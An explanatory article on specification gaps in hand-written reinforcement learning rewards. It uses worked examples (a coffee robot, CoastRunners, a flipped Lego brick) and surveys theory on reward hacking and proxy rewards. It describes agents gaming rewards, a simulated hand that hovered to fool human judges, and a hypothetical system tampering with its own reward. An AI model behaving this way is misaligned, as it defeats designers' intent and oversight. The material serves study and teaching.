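# Specification Gaps in Hand-Written Rewards and Task Specifications for Reinforcement Learning

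## Reinforcement learning and the written specification

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used the method to beat the best human players at Go, to steer stratospheric balloons and to control robots.

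In reinforcement learning, the specification is everything the designer writes to say what the agent should do, including what earns reward. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe specification as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. They find this fairly easy for some tasks, such as picking out the pictures that contain a traffic light. For many others, precise mathematical language does not capture what the designer has in mind. If the written version omits a condition that matters, the agent can score well by behaving in ways the designer would reject, and those behaviours make up a specification gap.

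### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook (2018), describes it as a series of time steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a reward. The move from one state to the next is called a transition, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next state, given the current state and the action. Nothing earlier may affect these probabilities, so the state has to include whatever still matters about the past. For a robot that delivers coffee, the state must include both its position in the building and whether it is carrying a cup.

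One run of the task, from a starting state to an end, is an episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward that follows the first action, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The reward that follows the k-th action has weight γ^(k−1), so only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and all rewards count equally when γ = 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it makes quick solutions score higher than slow ones.

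A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify a single action or a probability for each action. Because both the policy and the environment can be random, the same policy may collect different returns on different runs. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

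Many algorithms search for such a policy by alternating between two steps, which *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calls policy evaluation and policy improvement. In evaluation, the algorithm estimates from experience how much return the current policy collects. In improvement, it uses that estimate to choose a new policy. The algorithm's only information about what the designer wants is what the designer wrote. Sutton and Barto reduce the interaction between agent and environment to three signals (actions, states and rewards), and only the reward defines the goal. The designer has to choose rewards that, when maximised, also bring about what the designer wants.

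### A robot that fetches coffee

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an office drawn as a grid. The agent moves in four directions, picks up coffee at a coffee machine and delivers it to an office. Some squares hold decorations, which the agent breaks if it steps on them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still uses a version of the coffee task as a test, with a reward of 1 for completing the delivery and 0 otherwise.

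Suppose the building contains one decoration, a vase, and the designer specifies only a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 at every other step, a discount factor of 0.9, and an episode that ends when the coffee arrives. The shortest route past the machine to the office takes 6 steps and goes over the vase, while the shortest route that leaves the vase standing takes 10.

On the 6-step route, the robot receives five rewards of 0 and then a reward of 1, so its return is 0.9⁵ = 0.590. On the 10-step route, it receives nine zeros first, so its return is 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The return for breaking the vase is about one and a half times the return for avoiding it. Every other policy delivers later than the sixth step or not at all, so the best policy under this specification breaks the vase.

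The fault lies in the reward, which is 1 whether or not the vase is broken. The robot's camera may have picked up the vase, and the state may even record whether it is whole. The algorithm found the true optimum, so a better one would only find the 6-step route sooner. Knox and colleagues repeat a point made by Dario Amodei and others in 2016, that leaving an outcome out of the reward amounts to declaring indifference to it. They also dislike the common terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for the resulting behaviour, because both imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function.

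A designer who remembers the vase still has to express it in terms a program can compute. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that should move a mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might code this as a formula that encourages the robot to keep some distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Distance is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for not breaking things.

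### What a specification contains besides the reward

The reward is the most visible part of what the designer writes, but other choices also help determine which policy is best. Knox and colleagues include the termination conditions, the discount factor and the duration of a time step in the problem specification. They examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving in detail and found that only one thoroughly described all of these and its reward function. They had to write to the other authors for the missing information. The training environments, including the states in which episodes start, are also part of the specification.

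The coffee robot example shows how much these choices can matter. Each row below keeps the reward of 1 on delivery and changes only one other thing.

| Specification | Return, 6-step route over the vase | Return, 10-step route around it |
|---|---|---|
| As first written (γ = 0.9) | 0.590 | 0.387 |
| No discounting (γ = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Time step half as long, γ still 0.9 | 0.314 | 0.135 |
| Episode stops after 8 steps | 0.590 | 0 |
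| Episode stops, unpaid, when the vase breaks | 0 | 0.387 |

Termination has the largest effect. A limit of 8 steps, which a designer might add to save computing time, makes the careful route worthless. Ending the episode when the vase breaks makes the careful route the best one. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote their version of the task this way, with no reward for an agent that steps on a decoration, but they had anticipated that the decorations would matter.

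No choice of discount factor makes the agent prefer the route that spares the vase. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, γ⁵ is larger than γ⁹, so the shorter route still has the higher return. At γ = 1 the two routes tie, as does every other policy that is certain to deliver eventually. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the same difficulty. A robot earns +1 for escaping from a maze, without discounting, and shows no improvement, because an escape after a thousand steps scores the same as one after ten.

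In other tasks, the discount factor alone determines which policy is best. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes an agent that can go round either of two loops. One gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other gives a reward of 2 one step later. The first loop is optimal if γ is below 0.5, and the second if it is above 0.5.

Discounting applies per time step, not per second, so its effect depends on how long each step lasts. Driving software often uses steps of 100 milliseconds. At that rate, Knox calculates, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks a reward to a tenth of its value in 2.19 seconds, and a factor of 0.99 does so in 22.9 seconds. Even at 0.99, a collision 30 seconds ahead carries only about 5 per cent of its written penalty. A designer who chose 0.99 because it looked close to 1 may not have intended to discount the collision so heavily.

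Training environments determine which situations the return covers. If the robot trains in a building without a vase, the 6-step route does no damage there and the designer has no chance to notice the omission. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sees this as a general difficulty. Designers picture scenarios in which their reward would encourage the right behaviour, but an agent exploring a large environment ends up in others, where the same reward can be counterproductive.

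### Why designers write specifications by hand

An agent can also learn from examples. It may imitate a person who demonstrates the task, or a program may infer a reward from a person's choices between pairs of attempts. Rudner and Toner point out that imitation requires a person who can demonstrate the behaviour. Roy argues that the designer of a written reward can rate solutions without knowing how to solve the problem, so the agent can end up better than any human teacher. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that learned reward models are often computationally demanding to run inside fast simulators and hard to correct when a policy misbehaves. Reward code takes little computation to run, and a person can read it.

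Toro Icarte and colleagues remark that agents do not naturally perceive rewards, even in the real world, and that someone has to program them. Even the simplest reward for the coffee robot requires code that detects a delivery.

A reward of 1 when the test passes, and 0 otherwise, is often too rare a signal to learn from, although it is close to Sutton and Barto's advice to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." Until the coffee robot makes its first delivery, every reward it receives is 0, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one policy to another. A robot that picks among four directions at random follows any particular 6-step route about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. That is manageable on a small grid, but a robot arm that has to fit a charger into a socket may practically never succeed by moving at random.

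Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), call such rewards sparse and say that practitioners rarely use them unchanged. Practitioners usually write a dense reward instead, which gives reward at many steps, for instance for bringing the gripper closer to the charger. Adding extra reward of this kind to speed up learning is called reward shaping. In the small grid task that Booth and colleagues used for their own experiments, algorithms could still often learn from the success measure alone, but more slowly.

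Lee and colleagues measured how much sparse rewards reduce success on harder problems. They trained simulated robots on 12 tabletop tasks, such as rolling objects or inserting a peg. Policies trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise succeeded in 17 per cent of evaluation episodes, compared with 74 per cent for policies trained with the dense rewards that people had written for the benchmark. However, human-written rewards do not guarantee success. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, policies trained with them succeeded only 8 per cent of the time.

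A language model can now do some of this work. In the same experiments, GPT-5 wrote the reward code from an instruction, examined videos of the trained policies and revised the code over five rounds. Its rewards reached 90 per cent on the tabletop tasks and 42 per cent on the humanoid ones. The comparison favours the model somewhat, because it could revise its rewards after seeing the results, while the human rewards stayed fixed. The model's reward code is still a written specification, and it is based on a sentence that a person wrote.

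*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that a task typically allows many different rewards whose optimal policies perform equally well on it. A designer can therefore look for one that is easier to learn from, but risks choosing a reward that only appears to have equally good optimal policies. In practice, people search by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function this way.

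### Numbers, subtasks, and automata or formulas

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms require the goal to be written as a reward that depends only on the current transition. Researchers have developed alternatives with more structure. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) justify one family of these alternatives on the grounds that learning from sparse rewards may take very many interactions and that complex behaviour can be hard to express as a reward function.

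The simplest way to specify a task is with a numerical reward, such as the 1 on delivery, perhaps with other terms and a weight for each. A designer can instead divide the task into subtasks, each with its own condition for being finished, so that the robot first learns to fetch a cup and then to carry it to the office. The designer can also write an automaton or a formula that states which events must happen and in what order. A reward machine, for example, is an automaton that gives reward according to its current state. Toro Icarte and colleagues sketch one for coffee delivery, with a state that gives no reward until the robot has the coffee and another that gives reward once the robot has delivered it. A formula in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, would require that the robot eventually has coffee and after this eventually reaches the office. None of these versions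 of the coffee task refers to the vase, and the 6-step route satisfies all of them.

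## What a specification gap is

A specification gap is a set of policies: those that come out best under the written specification in a particular environment, minus those that the designer would accept. In symbols,

Gap(S, E) = Best(S, E) \ Acceptable(E)

Here S is the specification, E is the environment, and the backslash means "without". If S is a reward, Best(S, E) contains every policy with the highest expected return in E. If S is a formula or a pass-or-fail test, which does not rank policies, Best(S, E) contains every policy that passes. Acceptable(E) contains the policies whose behaviour in E would satisfy the designer, even on criteria the designer never wrote down.

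Under the discounted coffee reward, all the highest-scoring policies break the vase, so they are all in the gap. Without discounting, careful and careless deliveries tie for the highest score, and training might produce a careful robot by luck. The gap remains because the specification doesn't score careful policies higher than careless ones.

The gap depends on E as much as on S. If someone moves the vase from the short route to a shelf, the reward and the best route stay the same, but the gap disappears because the designer no longer objects to that route. If someone puts the vase back after training, the gap returns even though the code hasn't changed. It therefore makes little sense to call a reward correct without naming the environment.

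### Underspecified and overspecified

Researchers often call a faulty specification underspecified, meaning that it leaves too much open. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) define "underspecified" and "overspecified" precisely for tasks without randomness. They start with one target behaviour, a sequence of states and actions. A specification is correct if the target is optimal under it. A correct specification is underspecified if some other behaviour is also optimal, and overspecified if the target is the only optimal behaviour but a shorter specification would have had the same effect. The length of a goal is the number of facts it lists, and the length of a reward is the number of non-zero entries in the reward table.

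A reward can be underspecified without having a gap. For example, a reward that lets the robot pass a pillar on either side is underspecified, but both sides are acceptable. Not every gap comes from underspecification in this sense, either. If the careful route is the target, the discounted coffee reward is incorrect, because the careful route is not optimal under it.

Rani and colleagues warn that overspecification may shrink the set of optimal policies and so prevent creative solutions, although their formal definition measures only length. The lost policies are those in Acceptable(E) but not in Best(S, E), the reverse of the specification gap.

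Rani and colleagues found that people overspecify more often than they underspecify, the reverse of what they had expected. They asked 15 people to write goals and rewards for three small tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase. Of the 45 rewards, 24 were incorrect, 16 were correct but longer than necessary, and only 4 were underspecified. The most common mistake in the goals was including a fact that should be true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase. However, each task had only six or seven facts, and participants chose from a list of them. Because they never had to think of a fact that wasn't listed, the study provides little evidence about how often designers forget things.

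### A specification relies on facts about the world

Software engineers ran into the same dependence on the environment in the 1990s, in requirements engineering. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo's requirements are that nobody enters without paying and that everyone who has paid can enter. The control software cannot detect people entering. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Its specification can therefore mention only coins, pushes, locking and unlocking.

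To connect these signals to what the zoo wants, Jackson and Zave add facts about the turnstile. Each entry requires a separate push first, nobody can push a locked barrier, and hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. The specification requires the software to lock the barrier within that time whenever the number of pushes reaches the number of coins. Pushes therefore never exceed coins, and since entries never exceed pushes, they never exceed coins either.

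Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the general pattern as

E, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that the requirement R follows logically from the environment facts E and the specification S together. Suppose the damping wears out and two visitors can push half a second apart. Software that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, and the second visitor gets in free. Jackson attributes failures of this kind to the requirements work rather than to the program.

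The vocabulary comes from a later paper by Zave and Jackson, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Drawing on that paper, the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines a requirement as a statement of what the customer desires, and a domain assumption as a description of the world as it is regardless of the machine. A specification must be directly implementable and support the requirement. Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing."

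A specification gap is empty if two premises, that a policy is best under S and that the environment is E, are enough to conclude that the designer will accept the policy. The designer of the coffee robot unknowingly relied on a third premise, that nothing breakable stood on the shortest route.

### Why nobody can list all the assumptions

The frame problem, from the early, logic-based period of AI, shows how long a complete list of assumptions would be. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a program paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. It cannot deduce that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving changes the colour. Someone has to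 add a statement that moving an object does not change its colour. With M actions and N properties, almost M × N such statements are needed.

Logicians have largely solved this technical problem with a default rule that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that it changed. A reward designer has a similar problem, but with preferences instead of facts. The designer wants coffee in the office and nearly everything else in the building left alone. The default rule would help a program predict that a broken vase stays broken, but it would not penalize the route that broke it.

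A designer who tries to cover everything at once by penalizing any change to the building must still decide which changes count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes an astronomical number of particles, because they all stop being fridgeons. To exclude such a contrived property, the designer has to judge which properties matter, and the penalty was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

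The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action works. McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, introduces it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which nothing in the puzzle excludes. When the person posing the puzzle rules out a bridge, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. After hearing the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

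No finite list of exclusions would stop these replies. McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, a form of reasoning in which one conjectures that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the puzzle and common sense. He thought this was safe as a rule for solving puzzles, but only a hypothesis when crossing a real river. Writing about requirements, Jackson similarly says that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

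In a small artificial environment, the list is finite. The usual computer version of the puzzle describes each state by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. It cannot represent a bridge, so no solution uses one. A designer could in principle check every policy in an environment like this and establish that the gap is empty, but the result would not apply to a real river.

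### Five kinds of omission

A designer can leave out an effect of the agent's actions, a condition for completing the task properly, an assumption about the world, a limit on how the agent may do the task, or the rate at which one desirable outcome may be traded for another. These kinds of gaps overlap, but they need different fixes.

The vase is an omitted effect. The robot does deliver the coffee, and the damage concerns something that the task description never mentioned.

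In the best-known example of an omitted condition, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a sparse reward for stacked bricks, so the team added shaping rewards for earlier stages. The arm received 0.125 when its fingers were near the first brick, 0.25 when it had grasped the brick, and 1 when it had stacked it.

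The team's description of the reward counts the brick as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, which they say is possible only if the arm is holding it. While designing the reward, however, they saw the arm flip the brick over instead, and they explain that the program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identify that point as the brick's bottom face, which ends up high when the brick lies upside down. They add that a fuller description of a stacked brick would also require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

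The flip falls in the grasping test's specification gap because the test counted it as a grasp. A stacked brick earned four times as much reward, so the flip was not the best behaviour under the whole reward. Popov and colleagues eventually got the arm to stack the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions.

The boat-racing computer game CoastRunners provides an example of a false assumption about the world, described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing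 games.

The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

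OpenAI's team took this reward from the game and assumed that a high score required going round the course. The assumption failed because of where the targets stood and because they reappeared after being hit. If they had stayed down, a lap of the lagoon would have earned points only once, and the agent would have gained nothing by continuing to circle, even under the same scoring rule. Krakovna and colleagues later described the points as reward shaping, which suggests that they supplemented some reward for finishing, but in OpenAI's account the team relied on the score itself.

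Limits on means matter when the agent reaches the right result in a way the designer meant to exclude. Besides the bridge and the helicopter, McCarthy's awkward solver proposes that two people row while the others hang on to the outside of the boat. This gets everyone across and respects the stated limit of two seats, but the puzzler took for granted that only people with seats would travel.

Finally, a designer may list everything that matters but leave out how much each thing matters. OpenAI describes a hypothetical agent that learns from many racing games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, then applies that penalty where the stakes are higher. A designer who copied the number by hand would make the same mistake. Penalties also determine how much risk is acceptable, even if the designer doesn't think of them that way. If a crash loses 1,000 points and a short cut gains 1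 point, the short cut is worth taking whenever it adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash.

### Failures that look similar

An agent can misbehave for reasons other than a specification gap. A designer can tell whether a gap is responsible by checking whether the bad policy scores highest under the written reward or passes the written task specification.

Unwanted behaviour often does not indicate a specification gap, because training simply failed. With Popov and colleagues' first reward, a policy that stacked the bricks would have had the highest return, but the algorithm never found one. In a second failure from the same project, the arm sometimes held the brick and would not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. At 0.25 a step, holding a brick for a whole episode gives a return of at most 37.5, whereas policies that stacked reliably got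 more than 100. On those figures, holding was not optimal and training had got stuck. If an earlier draft of the reward had given more for holding than for stacking, the same behaviour would have been a specification gap, and a video of the arm could not distinguish the two cases.

In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a policy that does well in training but pursues a different goal when conditions change. Suppose the coffee machine always stood beside a red door during training, and the robot learned to go to red doors. After someone moves the machine, the robot goes to the door and comes back without coffee. It earns a return of 0, so the written reward correctly ranks the new behaviour as bad.

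Errors in a learned reward have a different origin from omissions in a written one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that people trained to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The error arose because the judges misread the videos; no one had written a test for grasping. Better camera angles or further feedback could correct it, but there was no formula to rewrite.

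An agent may also interfere with the reward itself, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. They observe that every specification exists physically somewhere, either on a computer or in a person's head. An advanced system might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value. They treat tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming, but keeping it separate is useful in practice. A designer can close a gap by adding the missing condition, but an agent that can overwrite the reward can overwrite that condition too. The distinction is less clear when the specification consists of people's preferences. A system that routes traffic to please its users could give good directions, or could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

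Some tasks cannot be specified in the chosen form. Rani and colleagues prove that no goal can make a needless detour optimal when the best plan is the shortest one, because a shorter plan reaches the same end. They also prove that some reward always can, provided that the behaviour never returns to an earlier state. Their proof uses a reward of 0 everywhere, which would be useless as a specification because it makes every policy optimal, not just the detour. If every specification in a given form either excludes the intended behaviour or also allows something bad, there is a gap even though the designer has not forgotten anything, and the designer has to change the form to close it.

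### Hard cases

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator. By the definition, this is a gap in the simulator, because sliding scores well there and the designer does not want it. On a real floor, the same policy might go nowhere and score badly, which would put it outside the gap. Fixing the simulator would close the gap without changing the reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue against dismissing such cases as mere bugs, because the designer made a false assumption about the physics, and a designer of real traffic software could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that the road network's computers have no security holes.

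A policy can surprise its designer without falling in the gap. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that astonished human experts and turned out to be pivotal. Its designers wanted it to win at Go, and it did so within the rules. A penalty for odd moves would have excluded this one, which is the risk of overspecification. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum and concede that no objective test separates them. Under the definition, the designer decides, and may come to like a policy only after seeing it. The designer has to judge what the agent actually did, unlike the people who watched the hovering hand and approved of a grasp that never happened.

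The definition is least helpful when the designer has not decided what they want. Jackson and Zave ask whether the zoo's requirement is about the turnstile, the admission of visitors, or the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers might recommend free entry, or selling the zoo for its land. Until someone chooses, Acceptable(E) has no definite boundary and neither does the gap. Policies that are bad on every reading belong to the gap, but those that are bad on only some readings remain undecided. A designer who works by trial and error may decide about such a policy only when an agent produces it.

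Even when their intentions are settled, two people can use the same reward for different purposes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses an Atari game to compare learning algorithms wants to know which one scores highest, and does not care whether it exploits a loophole. That researcher would count the CoastRunners policy that stays in the lagoon as a success, but the same policy falls in the specification gap for someone who wants the boat to finish races.

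### The objection to the word "gaming"

Knox and colleagues' complaint that "gaming" and "hacking" blame the agent is partly justified. In everyday use, a person who games a system understands its purpose and exploits its wording. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student copying the answers to a homework assignment, but the student knows what homework is for. The CoastRunners agent had a score to maximise and no information that the boats were in a race.

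The wording can also mislead engineers about the source of the problem. The agent in OpenAI's report had not misinterpreted the score, but the report describes it as subverting its environment and expresses hope for goals that agents cannot misinterpret. An engineer who thought the agent had misinterpreted the score might waste effort on improving the learning algorithm.

Krakovna and colleagues agree that the behaviour comes from the misspecified task rather than from any flaw in the algorithm. They define specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. That definition does not mention motives, so the disagreement is mostly about what the word "gaming" suggests. The objection would be weaker for an agent that had a model of what its designer wanted and acted against it, but neither the Lego case nor the boat case requires that explanation.

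The term is well established, so it makes sense to keep it for the behaviour and use "specification gap" for the fault in the written task. The gap can also exist before the behaviour occurs. When people played CoastRunners as a race, its scoring rule already rewarded staying in the lagoon over finishing, but this did no harm until an agent found it.

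## Why training turns an omission into misbehaviour

Leaving something out of a reward does no harm by itself. The coffee reward omitted the vase, but it also omitted the lights, the lift and the furniture, and the robot had no reason to damage any of those. An omission leads to damage when three conditions hold. First, training gives no weight to whatever the reward omits. Second, limited time, space or money forces a trade-off between what the reward counts and what it omits, as when the shortest route for delivering the coffee ran through the vase. Third, better training leads the agent to sacrifice more of what is omitted to gain reward. Each of these conditions can fail, and much of the theory is about when they do.

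### Indifference to what the reward omits

Under the coffee reward, two policies that differ only in what happens to the vase have the same return, so an algorithm that compares returns cannot distinguish them.

The best reply is that an agent indifferent to what its reward omits need not harm it. Designers choose rewards that usually correlate with what they want, so the omitted things may improve anyway. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic controller rewarded for average speed, although its designer wants short journeys. When people drive normally, high speeds and short journeys occur together, so this reward could shorten journeys even though it doesn't include journey time.

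Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a designer can rely on this. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

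"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true reward is 1 per room, but suppose the designer's proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. This pair of rewards is hackable because switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

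Now suppose the designer gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, and forgets only the kitchen. Any switch that raises the proxy return gains at least one room and loses at most the kitchen, which is also worth 1. The true return never falls, so this pair is unhackable.

That conclusion depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. It fails if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. Another always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in ten, for an expected return of 1.1 on both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.9.

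Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens once every random policy is available. On the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and it relies on writing the return as

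J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F_π(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, and F_π(s, a) is the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, then each reward defines one direction in which the return rises fastest. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small step goes uphill for the proxy and downhill for the true reward. The stochastic policies fill a solid region, so from a point inside it the agent can take a small step in any direction and still arrive at an available policy.

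The theorem holds even if we keep only the policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain a solid region.

When the set of policies is finite, however, the policies are separate points, and a designer can adjust the reward slightly until two of them tie, without reversing any preference. Skalse and colleagues used this to prove that every reward on a finite set has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. On a line, the return can only rise in one direction or the other, so the reward cannot be adjusted in this way.

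The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but it does not help designers find one if they cannot write the true reward. The attic-only reward is hackable on the same finite set.

Unhackability is also different from having no specification gap. The reward for the attic and bedroom is unhackable when the robot acts deterministically, but a robot that leaves the kitchen dirty can still get the highest possible score, so there is a gap. Conversely, suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the designer gives 1 for each. The true and written rewards are then a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic and bedroom has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but a lower true return (2.5 against 3). The best policy under the written reward still cleans the whole house, as the owner wants.

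Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." The definition includes pairs of policies that no training run would compare. A dishwashing robot could in principle do enormous good by neglecting the dishes and solving climate change, which makes its reward hackable, but nobody expects it to discover that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as canonical and particularly strict, and Laidlaw and colleagues consider it too restrictive to be useful. They instead say that reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on a correlated proxy earns a lower true return than the designer's intended base policy, such as ordinary human driving.

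### Limited resources connect what is rewarded to what is not

The robot that earns 1 per room cleans the whole house only if it has time, so a limited battery can create a specification gap even when the reward stays the same. Suppose the battery lasts long enough to clean either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen alone. The robot cleans the attic and bedroom because they earn a reward of 2 instead of 1, but their true return is 2.5, and the kitchen would have given 3.

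Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of such conflicts. A person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The proxy includes only J < L of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible, and C increases with every attribute, so lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum.

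Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure.

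Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. The squares add up to 100, and true utility is 16. As the system increases revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four values equal 5. The proxy is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.07 and the other two are 0. True utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who evaluated the system halfway would have concluded that the proxy worked.

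The loss in this example is limited because pushing well-being below zero would free no more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which true utility falls below any given level. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum value. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of revenue adds less utility for the attention it uses, until the exchange is no longer worthwhile.

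These conditions do not always hold. If each unit of revenue gained always lowers well-being by exactly one unit, and the designer values the two equally, the system can keep trading well-being for revenue without doing any net harm. The lowest level an omitted attribute can reach may also be tolerable.

A more serious objection is that the model assumes the conflict it is used to study. In a real task, two desirable things may improve together. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a case in the Atari game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane over a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger neural networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points, although points were not part of the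 reward they were trained on. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

### Stronger optimisation goes further

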